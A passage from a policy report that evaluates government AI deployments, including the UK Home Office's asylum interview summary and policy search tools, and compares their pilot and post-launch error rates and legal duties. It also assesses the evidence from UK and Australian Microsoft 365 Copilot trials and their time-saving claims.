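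A department can argue that two sets of UK requirements don't apply to a tool that only assists staff. Data protection law gives people extra safeguards against significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but these wouldn't apply if a caseworker properly considered the claim. The transparency standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. A department that regarded a summary as a minor aid could conclude that it didn't need to publish anything.

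Departments were slow to follow even the mandatory part. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the transparency standard. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines public spending, found only 33 records on the public site in January 2025. A shortage of AI can't fully explain the low number. *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), by the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, found that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed in autumn 2023 had already deployed AI. It also found that 70% were piloting or planning uses, though some of the deployed and planned uses would fall outside the standard.

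The committee also found that the government had no systematic way to collect and share what departments learned from pilots. If one department tested the invented tool and found the four omissions, another could buy it without hearing about them.

### One tool under three sets of rules

| | EU, if exempt | EU, if high-risk | Canada | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must produce evidence | Provider, only to justify the exemption | Provider, then the public body | Department | Department |
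| Before which event | Sale | Sale, then first use | Production | Use, for legal assessments |
| Time saved | None | None | Published efficiency information, with no target | Advised |
| Accuracy | None | Tests against the provider's threshold | Bias tests, but no overall accuracy test | Advised |
| Error severity | None | Part of risk management | Severity of the decision's impact, not of each error | Advised |
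| Downstream harm | None | Impact assessment before use, incident reports afterwards | Impact assessment before use, monitoring and appeals afterwards | Equality and data protection assessments |
| Result that would fail the tool | None | One worse than the provider's own threshold | None | None |

Canada's rules would apply to the invented tool most reliably, but the level they assign depends on the decision rather than the tool's errors. A product that omits decisive evidence from 0.1% of summaries could be assigned the same level as one that omits it from 10%, if departments used both for the same claims. The EU's high-risk duties would produce better evidence about those errors, but this tool would probably qualify for the exemption. In the UK, the result would depend on how closely the department followed the guidance.

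### Whether rules should include numbers

The argument that uses differ too much for a single error limit applies to these rules as well as to the US rule. The EU's high-risk list, for example, includes exam marking, border control and the water supply. A legal limit would also be hard to update as models improve, and suppliers might meet it by choosing easy test cases or defining "serious" narrowly.

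The alternative suggested for US agencies is for each buyer to set a limit for each use before testing, which avoids most of these problems. The EU comes close to this with thresholds set in advance, but it lets the provider choose them, and the provider profits if the product passes. The agency knows better than the provider how a missing hospital report can affect a claim, how many claims it handles and how often its staff already get them wrong.

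The agency could choose the number by asking experienced caseworkers to decide the same 200 past claims without the tool. The tool's 2% would look good if the caseworkers overlooked decisive evidence in 6% of claims. If they overlooked it in 0.2%, the agency should reject the tool unless caseworkers could catch nearly all of its omissions. If the two rates were closer, the agency would need a bigger sample, because four omissions in 200 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 5%.

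Some buyers would set the threshold badly. A small council may have nobody who can design the test, and a department that has already promised savings to ministers has a reason to choose a lenient threshold. Central government could help the council by publishing suggested thresholds and test sets for common tasks. To discourage lenient thresholds, Canada and the UK could require departments to add the threshold and the test result to the assessments and transparency records they already have to publish.

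## The UK Home Office's asylum summary and search tools

The hypothetical benefits tool closely resembles one that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has used on asylum claims since April 2026. The Home Office tool summarises the interview in which a claimant explains why they fear persecution. A companion tool searches the Home Office's policy notes on the claimant's country and writes answers to caseworkers' questions. The Home Office tried both tools on real claims in 2024 and used comparison groups, which is more than most of the buyers described so far did. But its pilots produced much better evidence about time than about errors.

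The interview is usually central to an asylum claim. Its transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the caseworker who decides the claim isn't always the person who conducted the interview. A claimant can normally appeal against a refusal, but if a wrong refusal isn't overturned on appeal, the UK may return them to a country where they face torture. The Home Office has a good reason to want faster decisions, because 62,171 cases covering 80,841 people were waiting for an initial decision at the end of September 2025.

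*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, names Methods Analytics as the company that helped develop the tools. The tools run on an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud service. The group identifies the model as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and is much weaker than today's leading models. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but the Home Office would have to test it on asylum interviews to know how many.

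### What the two pilots measured

The Home Office's research note *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, published on 29 April 2025, describes both pilots.

| | Summary tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
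| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Check on accuracy | Specialists read every summary before use | Users gave their opinions |
| Check on decisions | A sample of unstated size | A sample of unstated size |

The summary tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%, so reviewing one must have taken about 72 minutes without the tool and about 49 with it. The search tool saved them about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

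Because of the comparison groups, these figures are better evidence than the savings that staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs estimated for their own chat tool. They are still rough, because the Home Office chose offices that were available, not a representative set, and caseworkers logged their own cases. Each phase of the summary pilot had only 15 caseworkers in the comparison group, so a few slow readers could account for part of the gap. For the search tool, the two groups handled a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so easier cases are less likely to explain the saving.

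The Home Office said it would need a larger sample and the full costs of deployment before it could conclude that either tool was worth its cost.

Users' opinions were mixed. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase of the summary pilot answered the survey, and the Home Office discarded the second survey because only six people replied. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information. Some interviewees saved little time because the summary didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

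### Removing the faulty summaries first

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They judged 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete and removed them from the pilot. Caseworkers then handled those claims in the usual way.

This was the right way to treat the claimants, whose cases were real, but it meant the pilot tested the AI tool together with a specialist check. Caseworkers never used the summaries most likely to mislead them, so the Home Office's finding that the tool had no effect on decision quality does not show what happens when a faulty summary reaches a caseworker.

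The specialist check would be hard to keep in normal use because a specialist has to read the transcript to find omissions. At the comparison group's pace, that would take about 72 minutes per case, three times as long as the summary saves.

The Home Office also didn't publish the types of error or how serious they were. A summary that gave the wrong date for a journey and one that left out an episode of torture could both be in the 9%. If the specialists checked about one summary for each of the 334 test cases, they removed roughly 30. It would have taken little extra work to grade those by the effect each could have had on the claim, as the doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues did with clinical notes.

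The Home Office could have used closed claims to test how caseworkers respond to faulty summaries, without endangering anyone. It could have given some caseworkers the files with the faulty summaries, given others the files alone, and compared their decisions. The experiment with benefits caseworkers described earlier used much the same method.

The pilot did not measure the policy search tool's accuracy. The Home Office reported that 79% of the 39 survey respondents were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately, and 5% were not. The benefits experiment showed that users' confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

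### Why the check on decisions could easily miss harm

To see whether the tools affected decisions, reviewers examined a sample from each group using Calibre, the Home Office's system for recording quality checks. They upheld a similar proportion of decisions in both groups. The Home Office didn't publish that proportion or the number of decisions reviewed.

Suppose that reviewers had examined all 429 cases in the summary pilot, and that 10% of decisions were flawed without the tool. A standard formula gives the smallest rise in flawed decisions that such a comparison could reliably detect:

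*smallest detectable rise ≈ 2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]*

Here *p* is the share of decisions that are flawed without the tool, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of cases in the two groups. The 2.8 reflects the usual 5% limit on false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For the summary pilot:

*2.8 × √[0.1 × 0.9 × (1/334 + 1/95)] = 0.098, or about ten percentage points*

The tool would have had to roughly double the share of flawed decisions, from 10% to 20%, for reviewers to reliably detect the increase. If it had raised the share to 15%, they would have had only about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

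| Decisions reviewed | Flawed without the tool | Smallest rise reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 with the tool, 95 without | 10% | 10 points |
| 334 with the tool, 95 without | 40% | 16 points |
| 50 with the tool, 50 without | 10% | 17 points |
| 50 with the tool, 50 without | 40% | 27 points |

The formula makes the pilot's evidence look stronger than it is. It assumes that results vary equally in both groups, and a fuller calculation raises the ten points to about 12. It also treats every decision as independent, although a small number of caseworkers made all the decisions in the comparison group.

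The 10% base is probably generous too. Tuckett (2026), the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, calculated in *An inspection of asylum casework* that only 54% of decisions met the Home Office's quality standard in the year to October 2025, compared with the Home Office's own figure of 62%. Upholding a decision may be a looser test than meeting that standard, but if the two are similar, the rows with a 40% base are more realistic.

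The reviews were not very reliable either. In the same year, senior caseworkers rechecked technical specialists' assessments of asylum decisions and found only 38% satisfactory. Tuckett notes that this was an improvement on the previous 12 months, when the summary pilot took place. Errors by reviewers tend to make any difference between the groups harder to detect. The Home Office reported that none of the reasons for rejecting a decision related to the tool, but a reviewer who saw that a caseworker had overlooked a fact might not know that the summary had left it out.

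It would have been difficult to detect an effect on decisions in a pilot of this size, even if caseworkers had received every faulty summary. If they had noticed half the faults and each remaining fault had led to a flawed decision, the rate of flawed decisions would have risen by 4.5 percentage points. Detecting that rise reliably from a base rate of 10% would take about 830 decisions in each group. Checking summaries directly against transcripts takes much less work to find errors, and the specialists had already done it.

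### When the tools went live

The dates for the search tool are fairly clear. Tuckett found it in all the offices that decide claims by July 2025. For the summary tool, the accounts conflict:

- In January 2026, Open Rights Group gave that month as the planned date for the full rollout. It cited Norris (2025), in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament of 25 November by the minister then responsible for asylum.
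- On 24 March 2026, Norris told Parliament that the Home Office had piloted two tools "to date", although he had said on 12 December that the search tool was already rolled out.
- On 20 April, Norris described both tools as currently "in use" but added that the summary tool had "not yet been rolled out operationally". On the same day, Tapp (2026), in *Asylum*, an answer by another Home Office minister, gave April as the due date for its full rollout.
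- On 28 April, Norris said that the summary tool had become operational as of 27 April.

The launch most likely slipped from January to 27 April. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing of 2 June, also dates the rollout to April. Norris may have counted testing as use in his answer of 20 April.

Because of the delay, the Home Office had almost a year after the research note to improve its evidence. Its own researchers had recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring accuracy continuously in the early stages. When an MP asked in April 2026 about error rates, Norris repeated the pilot figures, including the 9%. He added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods.

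An MP also asked how the Home Office would make sure that caseworkers did not receive inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Norris replied a day after the tool went live. He said that arrangements for evaluation and feedback were "being set out", and described no check on individual summaries before use.

### The duty to inquire before deciding

About six weeks before the launch, barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson set out the legal case against the Home Office's preparation in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). In English law, the Tameside duty, named after a 1976 case, requires a public body to take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know before it makes a decision. The barristers argue that the duty is stricter than usual here because asylum decisions concern fundamental rights, and that it applies to the decision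 to adopt the tools.

They list what the Home Office should investigate. The evidence it has made public covers only part of the list.

| What to investigate | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| How often each tool gives inaccurate output | Summary tool: 9% faulty in the pilot, with no breakdown. Search tool: users' confidence only |
| Effect on the quality of decisions | Samples of unstated size, after specialists had removed the faulty summaries |
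| Bias | No significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality with the summary tool, but too few cases to test every characteristic. Similar outcomes across nationalities with the search tool |
| Alternatives to AI | None found by the barristers |
| Performance after rollout | Checks on a small sample of summaries |

As an alternative, the barristers suggest a tool that indexes the transcript instead of rewriting it. It might list the paragraphs that mention torture, for example, so that the caseworker reads the claimant's own words. An index couldn't misstate what the claimant said, though it could miss a relevant paragraph. The barristers also ask why the Home Office doesn't simply rewrite its country notes if staff find them hard to use.

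The advice was commissioned by a campaign group that wants the tools withdrawn. It relies only on public information, and no published court ruling has endorsed it. It assumes that the search tool, like the summary tool, gives no source references, but pilot users reported that the search tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. The advice also expresses doubt that the government's AI Playbook as a whole legally binds the Home Office.

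The argument about inquiry is still strong, because most of the list overlaps with what the Home Office's own researchers recommended. A court could find that the department should have investigated more, but the Tameside duty doesn't set a level of accuracy the tools must reach. If the Home Office measured a 20% error rate and went ahead anyway, it would have made the inquiry, and a claimant would have to challenge the decision on other grounds, such as irrationality.

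The barristers think the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not telling claimants about the tools or showing them the summaries. Claimants are best placed to notice when a summary of their own interview omits something important. They can already see and correct the transcript. Letting them check the summary as well would take time and often require an interpreter, but it would catch errors that a busy caseworker might miss.

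The Home Office assessed the tools' effects on equality and data protection before the pilots, according to Norris. In April 2026 he said the department intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both tools were operational.

### The reply that caseworkers must read everything

The government's main answer is that the tools don't decide claims. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers are "required to read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant". He added that the department's regular quality checks assess whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of a claim.

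The barristers accept that no legal issue would arise if caseworkers followed this rule, using a summary as an aid but still properly considering the whole transcript. They doubt that this happens, because a summary saves little time if the caseworker also reads everything. Illingworth (2026) agrees in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*.

The pilot figures don't show whether caseworkers who had a summary still read the whole transcript closely. They spent about 49 minutes on a transcript, so on average they didn't ignore it. They may have read the details faster because they already knew the outline of the story, and the Home Office designed the tool partly to help caseworkers refamiliarise themselves with a case. But they may also have read some pages closely and skimmed the rest. To tell the difference, the Home Office would need to record which pages caseworkers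 opened and for how long. The barristers recommend this kind of audit trail.

None of the 11 caseworkers the Home Office interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. They may have been right, but research on human review suggests that people often don't notice when a machine's suggestion has swayed them. The summaries the caseworkers saw had also passed the specialist check.

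Working conditions make the rule harder to follow. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers put quantity before quality. The Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main offices was meeting its quality target. A caseworker under that pressure has an obvious reason to rely on a two-page summary instead of a 50-page transcript.

### Error rates since the launch

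Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from normal use, and 22% failed the initial assessment. Specialists looked at 56 summaries again, and 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203. These figures come from *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by the immigration law news service EIN.

Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the tests were different. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. Since the launch, a summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for understanding the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. According to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, the marking form also covers relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts. A poor relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A serious omission might still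 lead a specialist to call the summary unhelpful, but the failure rate doesn't show how often such omissions occur.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation published on 12 October 2026, objects that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. That share rests on an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months, which may count some claims more than once, since fewer than 50,000 were waiting for an initial decision in November 2025. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true initial failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%, however many summaries the tool wrote, so the small share matters less for measuring errors than for protecting claimants. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary before use, but now a claimant with a faulty summary has to rely on the caseworker to notice.

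Errors on this scale could easily cancel out the savings. At the £30 an hour used in the first section's example, 23 minutes are worth £11.50. If 15% of summaries are faulty and caseworkers miss half of the faults, the tool stops saving money once a missed fault costs more than about £150 on average. The barristers cite a figure from The Times of around £4,000 per appeal. At that price, one extra appeal for every 26 missed faults would cancel out the saving, before counting any harm to the claimant. Caseworkers reading without a summary would miss some facts too, so the tool's net effect could be better than this estimate.

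The department's output doesn't show the savings either. EIN reports that the campaigners calculated there were about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Staffing, priorities or the mix of claims could explain both changes, so they don't show that the tool slows caseworkers down.

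There is even less evidence about the search tool. In April, Norris said specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that testing had stopped. Tuckett's inspection took place while the tool was already in use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the inspectorate has pointed to its earlier finding that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied".

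Harm to claimants would be hard to trace to either tool. Claimants don't know that a caseworker used AI, so they can't raise it on appeal. Tuckett also found that the Home Office had no regular feedback from appeal hearings on the quality of the original decisions. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, but Illingworth says it received only seven reports in four months. If even 15% of summaries are faulty, those reports cover at most a small fraction of them.

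The Home Office has not published a failure rate at which it would suspend the summary tool, and it did not suspend the tool over an initial rate of 22%. Both tools remain in use. The department has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage, but it told WIRED that it monitors their performance and will publish updated evaluations. The borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it chooses next year's inspections, but it won't confirm whether it is considering the tools.

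## Trials of office assistants in the UK and Australian governments

The Home Office designed its asylum tools for one kind of case. In late 2024 it also joined 11 other UK public organisations in a trial of a more general product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It drafts documents and emails, summarises meetings, and answers questions using files the user can already open.

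Australia's government had also tried Copilot a few months earlier. In both countries, evaluators mostly asked staff how much time they thought it saved and seldom checked whether the resulting work was right.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The best-known figure, an average time saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, comes from *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) by the Government Digital Service, which leads digital work across the UK government. The service ran the trial with 20,000 staff from 30 September to 31 December 2024 and surveyed users towards the end. The 7,115 who replied estimated their average daily saving by choosing a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. To calculate the overall average, the service used the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes.

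The average comes from the 36% of staff who answered. Only 2% of them said they had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two measures differ, but they suggest that keen users were more likely to reply. If everyone who didn't reply had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 staff would have been about nine minutes. The true figure is probably between nine and 26 minutes, assuming the people who replied judged their own savings correctly.

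The trial aimed partly to learn whether AI tools improve the quality of work, but the evidence on quality consists of users' opinions, because nobody assessed a sample of documents. Some users said their work had improved, while others worried about incorrect information. The Government Digital Service also couldn't establish how staff had spent the time they saved.

### Diaries and observed tasks

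*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), a more detailed study by one participating department, the Department for Business and Trade, covers 1,000 licences. About 70% went to volunteers and 30% to staff picked at random. The department asked users to keep a diary for one week in November 2024. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task without a licence.

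The department used the last two questions to correct the time savings. If a user threw the output away, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the department counted the time spent as a loss. For example, someone who spends half an hour on a task that would normally take two hours has saved 1.5 hours, but if they discard the result, they have lost half an hour.

| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After both corrections |
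|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The corrections removed more than two-thirds of the saving on data analysis and all of it on presentations. They may deduct slightly too much, because an extra task can be worth doing. But the uncorrected savings for every task clustered around zero, and a minority of very large ones raised the averages.

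Usage logs also give reason to doubt the larger trial's result. In this department, the average user gave Copilot an instruction or used it in some other way 72 times over 63 working days, or about 1.1 times a day. At that rate, each use would have had to save about 23 minutes to reach the larger trial's figure of 26 minutes a day. Staff in other departments may have used the tool more.

The department then watched 11 people do short work tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect) without knowing who had used Copilot.

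| Task | Minutes with / without Copilot | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of two reports | 12.6 / 41.6 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Short email | 7.5 / 7.7 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Presentation slide | 10.8 / 18.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Spreadsheet analysis | 25.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Each score averages two or three people, so differences in skill could explain any of these gaps. Even so, the slides show what a time survey can miss. Copilot users finished theirs almost eight minutes sooner, but their slides were much less accurate, and a time survey would record only the saving. In data analysis, Copilot users were slower and less accurate than the others, although diary-keepers had reported saving time. The department concluded that self-reporting had only a small effect on its time figures. This seems to understate the effect, since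 the results for two of the four observed tasks conflicted with the diaries.

The department asked about hallucinations over the whole pilot, so it has no rate for each task. Of the 300 people whose diaries it analysed, 22% had noticed false or misleading information, 43% had not, and 11% weren't sure. Most of the rest didn't answer. The 22% is the share of people who noticed an error rather than the rate of errors, and careless reading would lower it.

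The time users spent checking Copilot's output varied by task. They spent less time than usual in 51% of cases where it wrote an email, but more in 30% of cases involving presentations. In about 15% of data analysis cases, they either didn't check the output or couldn't compare the time with their usual checks.

### Why the department had no counterfactual

The Department for Business and Trade said its evaluation had no counterfactual (what would have happened without the tool) because it collected no data before the pilot and used its control group only for interviews and the observed tasks. Users guessed how long a task would have taken without Copilot.

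The department had chosen about 300 people at random, so it could have made a proper comparison between their work and that of similar staff it had not chosen. But it didn't collect diaries from the second group, and few of the first group returned theirs. Only 18% of the diaries came from randomly chosen staff, or about 54 people. Their response rate was roughly 18%, compared with about 35% for volunteers.

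The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement either, although the department consulted only six of them. Some users spent the saved time on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. The lack of evidence doesn't show that productivity stayed the same, because the department had not made productivity a key aim and collected little data on it.

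### Other UK trials

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, surveyed 1,716 users and a comparison group of 2,535 non-users about their work for *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). After adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, analysts estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This figure is hard to compare with the 26 minutes cited earlier. The department reports larger savings on single tasks, such as 26 minutes on searching for information, so the 19 minutes may be an average over eight tasks rather than their total.

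This design is better than the cross-government survey because it has a comparison group, but the department handed out licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often through managers or colleagues. Keen staff may have differed from the rest in ways that the adjustments missed. Users also rated the quality of their own work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, but again nobody assessed the work independently.

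HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random in a later phase of its testing. Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports that HMRC estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week after adjusting for uneven use and for who answered the survey. That is about 12 minutes a working day, less than half the cross-government figure.

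Programmers gave the highest estimate of time saved. In the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025), 424 survey respondents reported saving an average of 56 minutes a day between November 2024 and February 2025. But users of GitHub Copilot, the main tool in the trial, accepted only 15.8% of the lines of code it suggested, and only 39% of survey respondents had put AI-suggested code into a project. On an average day, 418 of the 1,100 people with an active GitHub licence used it. The saving could still be real, since one good suggestion can make up for many bad ones. However, the service acknowledged that respondents may have been too optimistic and may have counted the same minutes under several tasks.

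### Australia's two evaluations

Australia's whole-of-government trial ran from January to June 2024 with volunteer participants. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) covers about 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. The government chose Copilot partly because it could add the product to an existing contract with Microsoft, which, as described earlier, is the route with the fewest checks before purchase.

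In the final survey, 69% of respondents said Copilot made them faster and 61% said it improved their work. They estimated savings of around an hour a day on each of several tasks. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Key insights*, the savings on summarising, first drafts, searching and meeting minutes come to 3.8 hours a day, but these figures can't meaningfully be added together. The agency called its estimates a likely upper bound because they assume staff do each task every day. Two-thirds of participants used the tool a few times a week or less, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*.

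The Australian Treasury ran its part of the trial from May to August 2024, with 218 volunteers. Its *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) states that it did not measure time saved and had no robust counterfactual. Before the trial, 85% of respondents expected Copilot to speed up their work. Afterwards, 49% said it had.

Managers' views are useful because managers see the finished work and have less reason to defend a tool they didn't ask for. Managers in the two Australian evaluations gave different answers. About 65% of managers in the wider trial saw an improvement in their teams' quality and efficiency, whereas 65% of Treasury managers saw no effect on quality and 80% saw none on timeliness. Only 49 Treasury managers replied, so their answers are not conclusive. Managers may also be poor judges of the tool, since 61% of those asked during the wider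 trial could not confidently tell which work Copilot had helped to produce, and so could not single it out for closer checking.

The Treasury's evaluators calculated that a licence would cover its cost if a mid-level official moved 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work. By that standard almost any office assistant is worth buying, but the calculation leaves out training and the cost of mistakes.

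### Why people misjudge the time they save

Several weaknesses of these surveys push the estimates up:

- People who dislike a tool stop using it and ignore the survey. The Australian Treasury suspected that this had happened in its trial.
- Respondents have to imagine how long a task would have taken without the tool, usually well after finishing it.
- Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Staff who want to keep their licences also have a reason to be generous, and 82% of respondents in the UK cross-government trial said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.
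- Users may count time saved on work that they would not otherwise have done, or on drafts that nobody used.

Other features of the trials lower the estimates of time saved. The cross-government survey counted everyone who saved more than an hour as saving 60 minutes. Most of the trials lasted about three months, and a Microsoft representative told the Treasury that people can take up to 12 weeks to learn to use Copilot well. The UK trials also overlapped with Christmas. Users' estimates also leave out time saved for other people, such as a colleague who reads the minutes instead of attending the meeting.

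The errors that inflated estimates of savings were probably larger than those that lowered them, since estimates at HMRC and the Department for Business and Trade fell sharply once evaluators corrected for some of the inflation. But none of these trials suggests that the typical saving was zero.

Errors enter the calculation in two places. The user has to check the draft, and other people have to deal with whatever the user missed:

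*net time saved = time without the tool − time with the tool, including checking − time that others later spend on missed errors*

A careful user will include the time spent checking Copilot's output in their estimate. In the wider Australian trial, up to 7% of respondents said that Copilot had made particular tasks longer, partly because of this checking. Some participants read entire documents to look for hallucinations. But users can't report the time lost to errors they missed, because they don't know which ones they missed. Suppose that someone saves 26 minutes a day, but on one day in ten sends out a mistake that takes a colleague two hours to trace and correct. The mistakes take up an average of 12 minutes a day, so the organisation gains only 14 of the 26 minutes recorded in the survey.

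### Marking summaries blind

Amazon Web Services ran a trial for Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), between 15 January and 16 February 2024. The trial tested whether a language model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. ASIC staff summarised the same material, and assessors scored the summaries without being told which ones a model had written. The human summaries scored 81% and the AI summaries 47%, interest.co.nz reported.

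The test was small, though accounts of its size differ. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* quotes a news report of five submissions, while FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* gives about 50. The model had to find references to ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation, and give page numbers and context. It scored lower than humans on every criterion, according to Riotact (2024), and was particularly weak on nuance and context. The assessors generally agreed that its summaries could create extra work because staff would have to check the facts.

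The model was Llama2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. It was far weaker than today's models, so the scores don't show how well a current one would do. Amazon and ASIC both said at the time that other or future models might do better. The test's design is more useful today than its result, because it measured the output directly and compared it with what staff had written. The test was also run offline ("an offline experiment", in the words of an ASIC official quoted by FST Media), so assessors could find the model's weaknesses before anyone relied on its summaries.

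Few public bodies seem to have published newer blind tests of office assistants. One example is the set of observed tasks at the Department for Business and Trade in February and March 2025, where people with Copilot wrote better summaries than people without it, in less than a third of the time. This fits with the improvement in models since ASIC's test, but the department tested people using AI, not AI alone, and only five people did the summarising task. The study of AI scribes by researchers at the US veterans' health service, described earlier, is newer and larger, but it covers a specialised product.

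The staff time required doesn't explain why such tests are rare. If 100 staff each did an hour of observed tasks and markers spent another 100 hours marking the results, the test would take 200 hours. By the Government Digital Service's own estimate, the 20,000 people in its trial were saving about 8,700 hours a day.

### How much evidence drafting needs

Public bodies can reasonably ask for less evidence when the work is low-stakes. A person who asks Copilot to polish an email knows what it should say and will read it before sending it. A second email can usually correct any error that gets through. An accuracy check on 299 cases, like the one described for clinical notes, would take more work than fixing most of the errors it would prevent.

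Copilot also has benefits besides saving time. The Department for Business and Trade found that neurodivergent users were more satisfied with it than other users and more likely to recommend it. One user with a hearing disability could relax a little in meetings because they could look up anything they missed. Some Australian Treasury staff reported similar benefits. An employer might reasonably buy the tool for these users even if it saved no time.

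But whether the argument holds depends on the task, and an office licence covers many tasks. Data analysis is ordinary office work, and it was among the tasks that Copilot users did worst when their work was checked. A faulty spreadsheet can end up in advice to a minister. An Australian Treasury official also reported using Copilot to assess three suppliers' quotes against the department's criteria. The official said the job took less than an hour, including cross-checking, instead of six or seven. If the assessment had left out a strength of one bid, that supplier could have lost the contract without knowing why.

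Light evidence is therefore enough for drafting only if the buyer tests more consequential uses separately, as suggested earlier for a benefits agency.

### From drafting to casework

The UK's cross-government trial of Copilot included "operational delivery" staff, whom the Government Digital Service defines as front-line workers, including case workers. They were among the most satisfied users. The published results don't show whether these staff used Copilot on people's cases or only for general office work, and don't include a separate check on accuracy for them. A participant from human resources warned about errors in grievance and performance cases, where a mistake could affect someone's job.

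The clearest sign of wider use comes from Microsoft's account of the trial's results, which says that work coaches at the Department for Work and Pensions use Copilot to personalise advice for jobseekers. It also says that staff at Companies House, the company registry, use it to handle routine customer queries. Work coaches help people on benefits look for work, and bad advice could lead a claimant to miss out on a job or, in some cases, lose benefit payments.

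The Department for Work and Pensions says Jobcentre staff had no access to Copilot during its trial, which ran until March 2025. Both accounts can be true if work coaches started using it later. In April 2025 the department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot, which can't search the department's data. The department's evaluation covers neither that version nor Jobcentre staff, so the 19-minute figure can't be used to judge the quality of advice to jobseekers.

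Clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs used a related product, Copilot Chat, to draft notes. The UK evidence on legal work is thin. The Department for Business and Trade concluded that Copilot was less suitable for legal roles, where every word matters, but said it had interviewed nobody in those roles. None of these evaluations shows that a government used the trial licences to decide legal cases.

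### Whether the time figures led to larger purchases

HMRC offers the most direct link between a time estimate and a purchase. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that the department began with 32,000 licences in October 2025 and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot led to a projected saving of two million hours a year. The projection is plausible on HMRC's more cautious estimate of an hour saved per person per week, which for 50,000 people over 44 working weeks comes to 2.2 million hours. Staff must take a 90-minute course before they get a licence, which offsets about the first week and a half of each person's saving.

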